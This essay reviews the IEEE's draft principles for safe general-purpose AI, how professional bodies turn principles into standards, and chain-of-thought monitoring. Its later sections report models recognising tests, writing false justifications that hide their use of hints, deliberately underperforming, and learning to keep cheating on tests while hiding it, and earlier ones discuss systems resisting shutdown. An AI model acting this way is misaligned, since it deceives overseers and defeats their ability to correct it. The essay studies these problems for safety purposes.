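# Professional principles for the safe development of general-purpose AI

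## What the principles say and where they come from

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can perform many different kinds of task. It includes the large language models that people now use to write, program and look things up, and the agents built on them, which carry out whole jobs on a computer with little supervision. It excludes a chess program, which performs only one task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding term for AI that performs comparably to humans across intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would be far better than humans at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes "technical AI", which automates particular tasks, from "general AI", which aims at a generally intelligent agent. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox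 (2014) used AGI for systems of roughly human ability or above, and judged that no AI then in existence qualified.

Engineers and researchers have written principles for people who build general-purpose AI. A principle is a short statement of what developers should aim for, without a test of whether they have done it. A standard has requirements specific enough to check, and an organisation adopts it by a formal procedure. A state makes and enforces laws, which bind even people who never agreed to them.

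"People should be able to understand how the system reasons" is a transparency principle, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a developer has lived up to it. To turn it into a standard, someone has to decide which people, how much they should understand, and what evidence would count. A law can also impose penalties, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does for the handling of personal data, and companies can't opt out of that regulation by disagreeing with it.

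### The IEEE chapter and its writers

The principles come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that had more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries in 2016. On 13 December 2016, its programme on the ethics of autonomous systems released a long draft for public comment, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Most of the draft covers topics such as privacy, employment and weapons. The principles are in a chapter titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". A second draft followed in December 2017, and IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* collects the public's responses to it.

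The chapter's committee had six members when the first draft appeared. Its co-chairs were Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The other members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley; Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell; Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a computer security laboratory at the University of Louisville. Mallah had been on the programme's founding team since December 2015, according to his Future of Life Institute staff biography, *Richard Mallah*.

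The committee's membership explains much of what the principles say. Several of the six members came from the small group of researchers who already worried about AGI, and the committee relied on that group's writing: a paper on shutdown by Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues, Yampolskiy's paper on confinement, and Christiano's essays on control. None of the six listed a post at a company then trying to build AGI. The goals are therefore what informed outsiders wanted from developers, and no developer had promised to meet them.

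The IEEE did not adopt them either. Its summary of the second draft stated that the recommendations did not represent the IEEE's own views and were "the informed opinions of Committee members". The summary's heading refers to "Alleged" AGI, and its claim that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems approach human level is qualified with "according to some theories". A developer who says that it follows the IEEE's principles on AGI is following the advice of a few specialists, published under the IEEE's name. That advice may still be good, but it has to be judged on its arguments.

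### The seven goals

The committee asked AI teams to pursue seven goals, of which the first draft had five and the second added the last two. In plain words they are these:

1. Contribute to research on known safety problems. The committee pointed teams to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and to a research agenda from MIRI.
2. Make systems transparent, so that human operators can understand how they reason. Teams should build and share tools for inspecting and debugging AI, and do enough theoretical work to know how and why a system works.
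3. Build secure environments in which to develop and test systems that might be unsafe. This includes techniques for "boxing" a system, that is, for cutting it off from everything outside. The usual word for such an environment is now a sandbox.
4. Make systems fail gracefully. When a system meets conditions that it cannot handle, it should move to a mode known to be safe, such as stopping or asking a person. The committee had in mind inputs that an attacker has designed to cause errors, inputs unlike anything in the training data, and sudden jumps in the system's own abilities.
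5. Make systems corrigible. A corrigible system accepts shutdown and modification by the people responsible for it. Where shutting it down takes some work, it helps them, or at least does not resist.
6. Find ways for systems to learn complicated goals and behaviour from human feedback and examples, even though such feedback is expensive and people are inconsistent in giving it.
7. Give systems enough background knowledge about the world to foresee the unwanted side effects of an action and avoid them.

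Transparency, secure environments, graceful failure and corrigibility are the practical demands on this list. A reviewer can check whether a particular system's operators can follow its reasoning, whether it could have reached anything outside the test environment, what it does when it can't handle a task, and whether it stops when its operators tell it to. The research goal concerns what a team studies, and the goals on feedback and background knowledge concern how it trains its systems. These goals matter, but they are poor tests of a developer. For example, training on human feedback has become routine among makers of language models, so a reviewer can no longer use it to distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

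In its first draft, the committee asked teams to "work to ensure" transparency and graceful failure, but to "ensure" corrigibility. A general request to "seek to pursue" the goals covers all of them, so the difference is one of emphasis and would not hold up as a legal distinction. Still, a team that tried hard to understand its system and only half succeeded has arguably done what the committee asked on transparency, while a team whose system resists shutdown has not done what it asked on corrigibility, however hard the team tried.

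The transparency principle also sets a rough standard for how much understanding is enough. IEEE's committee wanted the system to be understood "at least well enough" to ensure that it would avoid certain failures, even after a rapid gain in ability or a move from a small test environment into the wider world. This standard ties the required understanding to a purpose, which most principles don't do, but it doesn't specify how a team would know it had met the requirement.

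### Why more capable systems need more care

Developers train many AI systems to maximise an objective function, a numerical score that represents what the developers want, but never perfectly. Drawing on Amodei and colleagues, the committee listed some of the failures that can result. A system may tamper with the source of its reward because that is easier than doing the task. It may go wrong in a new setting where what it learned in training no longer applies. Or, if it learns by trial and error, it may try something harmful simply because it has not tried it before.

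In a weak system these are nuisances. The committee claimed that they get worse as systems become more capable, by which it meant able to optimise more complex objectives, with more autonomy, in more kinds of situation. Part of this is close to common sense. A mistake does less damage when a model is drafting a paragraph for a person to read before sending than when it is changing settings on a thousand computers by itself overnight.

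The rest of the argument makes a stronger claim and goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off. So a system that plans well enough has a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, even if nobody built in a drive to do either. The committee thought that sufficiently capable systems were likely to behave this way unless their objective explicitly discouraged it.

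Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that essentially any level of intelligence can go with essentially any goal. This is his answer to the objection that a really intelligent system would notice that its goal was foolish and drop it. A system might understand that its makers meant something else, but that understanding would not by itself give it a motive to do what they meant. If he is right, greater intelligence will not repair a badly specified objective, and it makes the system harder to overrule when its goal conflicts with its operators' wishes.

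In 2016 this second part of the case was theoretical, and the committee supported it with conceptual papers but no observed incidents. A reader who doubts it can still reach most of the same list from the first part, since inspection, isolation and a safe way to stop are sensible for any powerful machine. The case for corrigibility depends most on the theory. Ordinary software does not resist being shut down, so without an argument like Omohundro's there would be little reason to list acceptance of shutdown as a separate goal.

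### Why safety is hard to add late

The committee's other premise was that some ways of building AI produce systems that are much easier to align with their operators' interests than others, and that a team may find it very hard to change its method late in a project. The committee compared two extremes. Natural selection produced the brain by keeping whatever small changes worked, and the result is extremely hard to understand, let alone to rebuild so that one could trust it with unchecked power. The other extreme is a hypothetical, perfectly rational system whose every step is open to view. The committee expected real systems to fall in between, as a mixture of human design and "hill climbing", which is gradual improvement by trial and error. Gradient descent is an example of hill climbing, and developers use it to train today's language models, which places present general-purpose AI uncomfortably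 close to the brain on the committee's scale.

As an example of an early choice that went wrong, the committee cited how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, or "string". One method is to store the length in front of the text. The designers of C instead put a zero byte after the last character, and a program reads until it reaches the zero. This was elegant and saved memory, but it left a program copying a string with no stored length to check. If the text is longer than the space set aside for it and the program does not check, the copying continues past the end of that space and overwrites whatever is next in memory. An attacker can send an overlong text whose final part replaces data the program relies on, in the worst case making the computer run the attacker's instructions. According to IEEE, such attacks, called buffer overflows, were still among the most common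 and damaging in 2016, more than four decades after the choice.

The committee claimed only that the vulnerability "could perhaps have been avoided" if C's designers had thought about security as well as efficiency. It was right to be cautious, because a stored length makes it easy to compare that length with the space available but prevents nothing unless the program makes the comparison. The analogy does show well how a design choice can benefit the designers at once and harm other people years later, as C's did in software that was too expensive to rewrite.

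The analogy with programming languages fits AI less neatly. Developers of language models train each new generation from scratch and could in principle change their approach each time, which the maintainers of a programming language cannot do without breaking their users' code. But AI developers carry over the same basic method from one generation to the next, so the models remain opaque. The analogy therefore applies much better to the method than to any single model.

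### Safe by design, and the safety mindset

If safety is hard to add late, the kind of safety a team builds in early matters. The committee recommended that potentially dangerous systems be "safe by design", meaning that external precautions should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes to plan. The committee's example of a failure is a system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and is prevented from doing so only by limits on its actions. Such a system may never do harm, but it is not safe by design because its good behaviour depends on those limits having no gaps.

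Sandboxes, monitors, limits on action and tripwires (mechanisms that raise an alarm or halt the system when it does something forbidden) therefore rank lower. The committee wanted teams to use all of them where appropriate, but as fail-safes, which limit the harm when something else has gone wrong. Building secure environments is still a goal because a team cannot know beforehand whether its design is safe. It needs a sandbox to find out, but it should not keep relying on the sandbox afterwards.

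The better kind of safety is also harder for anyone judging a developer to observe. A reviewer can examine a sandbox or a monitor directly, but it is harder to check whether the system would behave well without them, because the developer is rightly trying to prevent that situation. Good behaviour inside the restrictions is weak evidence, since the restrictions may be what produces it. This gives transparency a special role among the four demands. If people could determine a system's aims by examining its internal workings, they would not have to remove the restrictions to learn what it would do without them.

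The committee thought a checklist would not be enough, and it asked teams to cultivate a "safety mindset". It took the idea from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in 2008 that good security engineers habitually ask how someone could make a thing fail, while most engineers ask how to make it work. An AI system may fail without an attacker, because a training process that pushes a score upwards will itself find any loophole that raises the score. The committee suggested that teams practise on adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a model go wrong.

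The rest of the chapter is about institutions. The committee called for review boards to oversee such projects, open exchange of safety research between competitors, and freedom for researchers to raise concerns about their own laboratory with people outside it without fear of retribution. It also asked for designs whose good results do not depend on the virtue of their operators.

### From future systems to products

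In both drafts, the committee looked ahead, writing about "future highly capable AI systems" and addressing teams whose work was meant "to eventually become highly capable". In late 2026, companies sell general-purpose AI to the public and to businesses, and people disagree about whether any of it amounts to AGI. The goals do not depend on the answer, because the committee tied its concerns to rising capability and autonomy without setting a threshold.

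The change of setting does alter what developers must do to meet the goals. The committee worried about the step from a small test environment to a large world, and a developer now takes that step with each release. The committee's "operators" were, by implication, the team that had built the system. A commercial model has a developer, business customers who build services on it, and users who type instructions into those services, so somebody has to decide whose order to stop the model must be followed. The late repair that the committee warned against is now routine. A company that discovers a fault in a model already on sale has to patch, restrict or withdraw it while customers are relying on it.

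## How a professional body drafts a principle and turns it into a standard

At the IEEE, advice becomes a standard only after two procedures. In the first, volunteers draft advice for developers, the public comments, and the volunteers revise their text. In the second, a board authorises a standards project, a working group drafts exact requirements, and a larger group votes on them. The chapter on AGI got most of the way through the first procedure and then stopped, so it is a useful case for judging how much authority a published principle has.

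### Volunteers write the first draft

*Ethically Aligned Design* came from committees in an Industry Connections programme. The IEEE Standards Association, the IEEE's standards-writing arm, uses that name for groups that explore a subject without writing standards themselves. The association formally set up the programme in April 2016, and its Standards Board supervised the work, according to IEEE (2018). Members could recommend new standards projects to the board but could not issue a standard.

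Winfield (2016), who co-chaired one of the committees, recalled that members worked to "a very demanding timetable", meeting mostly by phone and then face to face in The Hague at the end of August. The first draft came out in December, eight months after the formal start. By then more than 100 people had contributed to its eight chapters.

Every committee used the same form, which stated an issue in a sentence, gave the background with references, and then made a "candidate recommendation". The AGI chapter, for example, raises the issue of late repair and recommends that teams choose early on a method that will produce a system they can align. A reader can accept the issue and still dispute the remedy, which is an advantage in a draft meant for argument. But the form had no place for a test, so a committee could recommend something without saying how to check whether a team had done it.

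### The public comments

The public had twelve weeks, until 6 March 2017, to comment on the first draft. IEEE promised to publish the comments by 10 April and scheduled a June meeting in Austin, Texas, where the committees would consider them for "potential inclusion" in the next version. Winfield compared the process to the Requests for Comments that engineers used to work out the rules of the Internet. At the end of the year, IEEE reported that it had received more than 200 pages of comments.

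Some critics published their replies themselves. AGI Inc.'s research team called for fewer limits on research in *Artificial General Intelligence Inc's Response to IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design* (2017). It wanted ethical oversight to apply case by case to particular product engineering efforts, because it believed no publicly known AGI system could endanger anyone in the foreseeable future. It thought the IEEE's "umbrella thinking" produced only hype and fear.

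The company was right about the systems of 2017, and the AGI committee had not claimed otherwise. But the company assumed in its proposal that safety can wait until there is a product to oversee, while the committee had argued, in discussing late repair, that it may not be able to wait. They disagree about when a design becomes too difficult to change, and a round of public comments can't settle that.

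For the second draft, IEEE posted every comment it received, changing only the font and spacing. The list of contributors has more than seventy entries, sixteen of them from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. It also includes Intel, the Czech general AI company GoodAI, and two groups that campaign for digital rights and free expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19. OpenAI and DeepMind, the best-known companies then trying to build AGI, do not appear by name.

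Some comments on other chapters also apply to the goals for AGI. Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, pointed out that a design can be fully visible and still be unintelligible. He argued that people often turn to AI because a problem is too complex for them, so they may not understand the solution either. He also objected to treating a stop as the safe outcome. An aeroplane's flight management system can cause an accident by stopping, so it needs a back-up or degraded mode in which it keeps operating safely.

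Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, listed industries in which he thought self-regulation had failed, including banking, car-making and pharmaceuticals, and asked the IEEE to recommend a way of creating "non-biased third party checks". The AGI chapter did call for review boards with impartial members, but the organisations doing the research were to set them up.

### What changed between the drafts

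In a year, the document grew from over eighty issues and recommendations in eight sections in the first draft to over 120 in thirteen sections in the second. The AGI committee added two goals to its original five. In each, it asked teams to explore a line of research, so the longer list was no easier to check.

The change to the wording on graceful failure was more useful. The first draft listed the conditions under which a system should "fail gracefully" but did not define the phrase, so a developer could have claimed that an error message was enough. The second draft defined it as shutting down safely or entering another known-safe mode. A reviewer can now ask which mode the developer has chosen and how the developer knows it is safe. The wording also covers Vlad's aeroplane, since a system can enter a known-safe mode without stopping.

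The committee also replaced the principle that ended the chapter. The first draft quoted Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", under which people should build a superintelligence only if it will benefit everyone and serve widely held ethical ideals. The second draft quoted the last of the 23 Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others had agreed on at a conference in January 2017. The wording is nearly the same, but the new version adds "rather than one state or organization".

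That addition makes it harder for a government or company to claim that its own success is what benefits humanity. The larger change was in authority, because the committee could now cite the agreement of a conference instead of one philosopher. But the endorsement was not very independent, because the Future of Life Institute had organised the conference and Richard Mallah, co-chair of the AGI committee, worked there.

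### The 2019 edition

In 2019 the programme published the finished First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. None of its eleven chapters is on AGI. IEEE explained in the acknowledgements that "for timing reasons" it could not include three committees' chapters, on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). It thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their leadership and described the committees' work as ongoing. The chapters could appear in a later version or elsewhere once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

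The First Edition also omitted extended reality, a much less heated subject, which is evidence against the idea that the IEEE left out AGI and weapons because they were too contentious. Nothing in the IEEE's stated reason suggests that it rejected the seven goals, but it did not accept them either. The First Edition left them as a draft, and a developer who cites them should say so.

One of the four practical demands has a counterpart among the First Edition's eight general principles, which apply to all autonomous and intelligent systems. Under the transparency principle, the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". This covers more systems than the AGI committee's version, including simple credit-scoring programs, but it requires less understanding of them, because an investigator can discover the basis of one decision after the event without understanding the system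 well enough to predict its failures. None of the eight principles includes a requirement to work in isolated environments or to build systems that accept shutdown.

### From a recommendation to a standards project

A recommendation enters the formal procedure when someone proposes a standards project and the Standards Board authorises it. The proposal specifies the standard's scope and sponsoring committee. The programme's members had three projects approved or under way when the first draft came out. A year later they had eleven, numbered P7000 to P7010, where the P marks a project that is not yet a standard.

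Of the eleven projects that IEEE described, P7001 dealt with transparency and P7009 with fail-safe design. None dealt with sandboxes or shutdown. Four concerned personal data: one covered privacy in general, one children and students, one employees, and one software agents that manage a person's data. A standards body does not write a standard for every principle on a list, and this selection probably reflects what volunteers were ready to work on. Data protection was a familiar problem, and a new European law addressed it. The selection certainly does not follow the AGI committee's view of what was most dangerous.

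On 21 September 2023 the board authorised a more recent project, P3396, on AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. The Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee of the IEEE Computer Society sponsors it, and a working group writes the text. IEEE still listed the project as active in May 2024. P3396 is to be a "recommended practice", an IEEE document that mostly sets out what readers "should" do, whereas a full standard sets out what they "shall" do if they claim to conform.

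The working group has to settle details that a principle can leave open. Suppose it took up the AGI committee's sentence on corrigibility, that a system should help its operators shut it down, or at least not resist, if the task is non-trivial. The group would first have to define "operators", which could mean the developer, a business customer or both. It would have to decide when shutting a system down counts as non-trivial. Then it would need trials that could reveal resistance, and a rule for how much resistance counts as failure. People who agreed with the original sentence might well disagree about every one of these decisions.

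### The ballot

When the draft is ready, members of the Standards Association who want to vote on it form a ballot group. Under the IEEE's long-standing rules, the draft has to meet these conditions:

- at least 75 per cent of the group return their ballots;
- fewer than 30 per cent of the returned ballots are abstentions;
- at least 75 per cent of the votes for or against are in favour.

If 80 people in a group of 100 reply, the return rate is 80 per cent and the ballot is valid. If 8 of the 80 abstain, the abstention rate is 10 per cent, well under the limit. To pass, the draft needs at least 75 per cent of the remaining 72 votes, which is 54.

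So "75 per cent approval" can mean the support of little more than half the group. The lowest possible figure is smaller still. If 75 ballots are returned and 22 are abstentions (29.3 per cent), 40 of the remaining 53 votes are enough. The association revises its operations manual, so anyone preparing for a ballot should check the thresholds in the current one.

A person who votes against a draft must explain what is wrong with it, or the vote does not count towards the approval rate. The drafters must respond to the comments. If they make substantive changes, or if objections remain, they send the draft and the outstanding objections back to the voters, who can change their votes. The *Ethically Aligned Design* committees had a much weaker duty to the public, which was to consider what people sent in.

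The Standards Board then checks that the drafters followed the procedure, without repeating the technical argument, and approves the standard for publication. A published standard normally stays active for ten years, and the IEEE has to revise it within that time or make it inactive. Ten years is sensible for a standard about bolts but very long for one about AI, though a working group can start a revision earlier.

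### Asilomar and the ACM

The organisers of the Asilomar conference used a quite different method. They collected candidate principles from earlier reports before the conference, and the people they had invited then discussed, reworded and voted on them. According to e-Discovery Team's *Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2017), a commentary by a lawyer, a principle was kept only if at least 90 per cent of attendees agreed to it. If 100 people attended, eleven could therefore remove a principle without proposing a better one.

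This method is fast and shows what the conference attendees think. If nine in ten of them accept that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, a developer can't easily dismiss the idea as eccentric. But attendees may not represent the wider field. The e-Discovery Team commentary noted that almost everyone at the conference wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared, but that its author did not yet see a strong consensus on this among AI businesses.

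The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a membership society for people who work in computing, wrote a code of ethics for its members. A volunteer task force revised the society's 1992 code, published successive drafts for comment by members and the public, and passed the final text to the ACM's governing council, which adopted it in June 2018. The code covers all of computing, so little of it is about AI. Under the code, however, members should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either reassess them frequently or not deploy the system.

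The advantage of the ACM's code is that it alone applies to identifiable people, who accept it when they join and whom the society can discipline. But those people may have little say in what their employer releases, and a developer can employ engineers who have never joined. A balloted standard is the most useful of these documents for judging a developer, because it contains requirements and its drafters have had to answer objections to them. It also takes the most time and work to produce. A conference vote or a members' code can cover subjects for which nobody yet knows how to write a test.

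### How drafting goes wrong

All these methods favour wording that people can endorse even if they agree on little of substance. The first Asilomar principle is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The e-Discovery Team commentary called this a "mishmash" and observed that hardly anyone favours the opposite. Another principle calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among developers. The same commentary pointed out that this conflicts with business models that depend on trade secrets, but an executive could still vote for the principle without saying which secrets the company would give up.

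Vague principles can last longer than precise ones, but somebody has to supply the precision later. The IEEE committee wrote its goals before today's large language models existed, and they still apply, largely because they do not prescribe a technique. A precise rule from 2016 might by now concern methods that nobody uses. The IEEE started projects to make its principles on transparency and fail-safe design more precise. None of the eleven projects did this for sandboxes or shutdown, so a reviewer had only the vague version of those principles from that programme.

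A slow process is harder to justify in a field that changes every few months. The IEEE had already authorised P7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, when the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2016, but did not publish it until 2021. Some of that time goes into answering objections, which makes a standard more valuable than a draft. The IEEE also made the delay matter less by releasing its drafts under a licence that let organisations adopt parts of them at once. A standard for how a team should work, such as P7000, also goes out of date more slowly than one for a particular kind of model.

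Drafting takes months, and participants are unpaid unless an employer pays them, so large companies can usually send more people than a charity can. The IEEE limits this imbalance at the ballot by capping each interest category, such as producers or users, at one-third of the group. Phone meetings also spare participants the cost of travel. Anyone can submit a public comment, but the sixteen student groups listed for the second draft suggest that the process attracts people who have the time, or who are perhaps commenting for a class.

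The committee for the AGI chapter consisted of outsiders, so corporate dominance was not a problem. This kept commercial interests out of the text, but it also left the committee without anyone who would have to carry out the recommendations and could warn the others which ones would be impractical.

The wider programme tried to broaden its membership, which grew from 100 people to more than 250 between the drafts, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive who commented on the second draft, still wanted more economists, anthropologists and other social scientists. She also suggested that a single page of questions would change people's behaviour more than a full report. That is probably true of busy engineers, and it is a fair criticism of a document with over 120 issues and recommendations.

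### The renewed initiative

The IEEE returned to the subject because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In June 2023 its Standards Association issued a communiqué on the need for standards to protect scientific integrity and public safety. The IEEE later cited the communiqué in advice to the US Agency for International Development. Also in 2023, the ethics programme's executive committee agreed to relaunch the programme as the Global Initiative 2.0.

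The relaunched programme has returned to an idea from the AGI chapter. It plans a report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", arguing for "Safety by Design" from the start of development rather than only reducing risks afterwards. It also set out to explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models, write toolkits for industry and government, build a community of "AI Safety Champions", and publicise the existing 7000 series.

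There is little sign so far of finished work from these plans. In October 2026 IEEE still said the initiative "will work on" the report and described the new standards as an exploration, and it named no completed document from either. In July 2026 the working group's site, which IEEE also runs, gave the same aims and had no list of publications. These pages may be out of date, but three years is a long time for an exploration, given that the original programme produced its first full draft in eight months.

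The older work has had wider influence. In July 2025, IEEE (2025) announced that a new international exchange for AI standards would include its more than 100 AI-related standards. It also credited *Ethically Aligned Design* with informing the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and parts of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. This is IEEE's own assessment, and it concerns the document as a whole, whose finished edition has no chapter on AGI.

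## Making a system's reasoning open to inspection

The word "transparency" covers documents about a system, records of what the system did, and insight into why it did it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its software, and the agent deletes a customer database. The developer's documents describe how it tested the model and which uses it considers appropriate. The agent's log contains every command and the time it ran. The right fix depends on why the agent deleted the database, which an investigator who has both the documents and the log may still not know. The agent may have misread an instruction, mistaken the database for a test copy, or deleted it because that was the quickest way to get rid of an error message.

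In the IEEE's 2016 draft, the committee on AGI asked for insight into a system's reasoning. The committee on research methods wanted something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would let people trace the computations behind a questionable result. Such a recorder supplies records, which give insight only if someone can interpret them. Documents are easier to supply than either records or insight, and some laws now require them, so a developer may be tempted to answer a question about its model's reasoning with a document.

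### How IEEE 7001 makes transparency testable

Most sets of AI principles include transparency. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft of the IEEE's transparency standard, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) cited a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, and complained that each set defined it differently and vaguely. The finished standard, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), came out in March 2022. IEEE (2021) lists it as active under the number 7001-2021, and it is free to read.

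In the draft, transparency means passing information from a system or its designers to somebody with an interest in it. The information has to be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that the person can understand. What people can understand and use differs, so the working group set separate levels for five groups:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why. Their level 1 is a manual.
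- The public and bystanders need to recognise the system as a machine and, at level 2, to know what data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designer tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and details of the training data.
- Accident investigators need to reconstruct what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses also need to know how the company works. Their level 2 is an ethical risk assessment that they can read, and their level 4 includes complete audit trails.

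Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and at each level an assessor decides whether the required property is demonstrably present. The result is a set of scores. In the draft's example, a fictional robot teddy bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for the other three groups. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that the bare claim "compliant with P7001" would be misleading.

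They give the levels for accident investigators in an abridged version for robots, in which each level includes the ones below it:

- Level 0: nothing.
- Level 1: a device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and investigators can play it back.
- Level 2: a log contains the robot's sensor inputs, its users' commands and its physical outputs, with dates and times.
- Level 3: the log follows an existing open or industry standard and also contains the robot's high-level decisions.
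- Level 4: the log also contains the reasons for those decisions.
- Level 5: the designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log.

Levels 1 and 2 suit a large language model at least as well as they suit a robot, because everything reaches the model as data and everything it does to the outside world passes through software. A developer can therefore store the prompts, the model's replies, the commands it issues and their results, along with the exact version of the model.

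Level 3 is harder to apply to language models. A robot's control program may have a separate part that chooses the next action, whose choices a logger can record, but a language model has no such part. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the closest thing to a high-level decision is often a sentence in which it writes down a plan.

At level 4 the developer can save the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. This text looks like a log of reasons, so saving it would probably pass a test that checks only whether a log exists. But the text may not contain the actual reasons for the action. The users' scale has the same weakness. Its level 3 requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?", which was beyond the state of the art for robots in 2021. Any chatbot can now answer that question fluently, but it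 writes the answer after the action, and the answer may not give the actual reasons either.

An assessor can close this gap by treating the word "honest" in the definition as a requirement and asking for evidence that the explanations match the causes. The working group asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand how the whole behaves, and it left the question open. It also left out AGI, to be added in a revision if necessary.

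The draft is more useful on how much transparency to require. In a second example, a fictional maker of hospital cleaning robots has to justify providing only level 3 transparency for investigators. It argues that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same argument, a general-purpose agent needs level 4, because it has an enormous range of behaviour and nearly all of it comes from training.

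### Reading the chain of thought

Developers can currently investigate a model's reasons by reading what it writes while it works or by examining the computations inside it. Reading is more common. Long tasks produce far too much text for people to read, so a second model, called a monitor, reads most of it and passes suspicious cases to a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

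When the method works, it is because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. On a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. A complicated plan to do something forbidden should therefore leave traces in the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered the method promising enough for developers to invest in alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' own choices could stop it from working.

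OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model support the idea that hard tasks leave traces. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes how researchers asked it to solve maths problems secretly while it did a programming job. They chose problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught it every time.

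Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal things that its actions don't. In November 2026 OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were in a test. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an account of recent research in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real programming sessions that OpenAI analysed. This matters to anyone relying on that test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

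### How faithful the written reasoning is

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured this in their company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. They gave both models test questions with hints about the answer, picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

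In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning that they had used the hints. A false justification is worse than an omission because it may reassure a reader who checks whether the argument sounds reasonable.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava disputed the measure in a conference paper of July 2026. They argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them, just as a student may properly work out an answer after a teacher's nudge towards it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The 25 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Claude's reasoning was faithful. It does show that a reader can't treat the written reasoning as a complete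 list of influences, and the objection doesn't excuse the invented justifications.

In a security simulation by AISI, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. According to Exame, OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation of why the monitor got worse. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. It could do little to rule this out because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

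One simulation of unknown size is a weak reason to stop monitoring the chain of thought. In other tests in 2026, monitors that read it caught problems that monitors of actions alone had missed. But if a plausible explanation can mislead a monitor, a developer should run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that does not, and investigate when either raises an alarm, even though this will produce more false alarms.

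The second monitor helps less when a model misbehaves by doing too little. A model that deliberately does badly on a test may take no suspicious action, so its reasoning may be the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases.

### Why training can spoil the evidence

Suppose that during training a model learns to pass programming tests by cheating, and writes in its reasoning that it is going to cheat. The developer adds an automated grader that reads the reasoning and deducts points for such sentences. Training makes whatever earns points more likely. The model can avoid the deduction by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and a grader that looks only for the sentences rewards both equally. If cheating still helps on the tests, the model will likely keep cheating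 but write reasoning that looks innocent, and the developer will lose the evidence that revealed the cheating.

The usual precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the graders. They see only the final answer and the actions, so no score depends directly on how the model words its reasoning. A monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its verdicts do not become part of the score. Engineers also have to be careful how they respond to these alerts. If they adjust the training after each one until the alerts stop, they put much the same pressure on the model's reasoning as grading it would.

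Process supervision rewards a model for good intermediate steps as well as good results. This may make the model safer, but it may require training on the chain of thought, which could make the reasoning harder to monitor. In a brief on the subject, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepted that process supervision might still be the right choice. It wanted developers to weigh this drawback against the benefit, and recommended standards for measuring monitorability.

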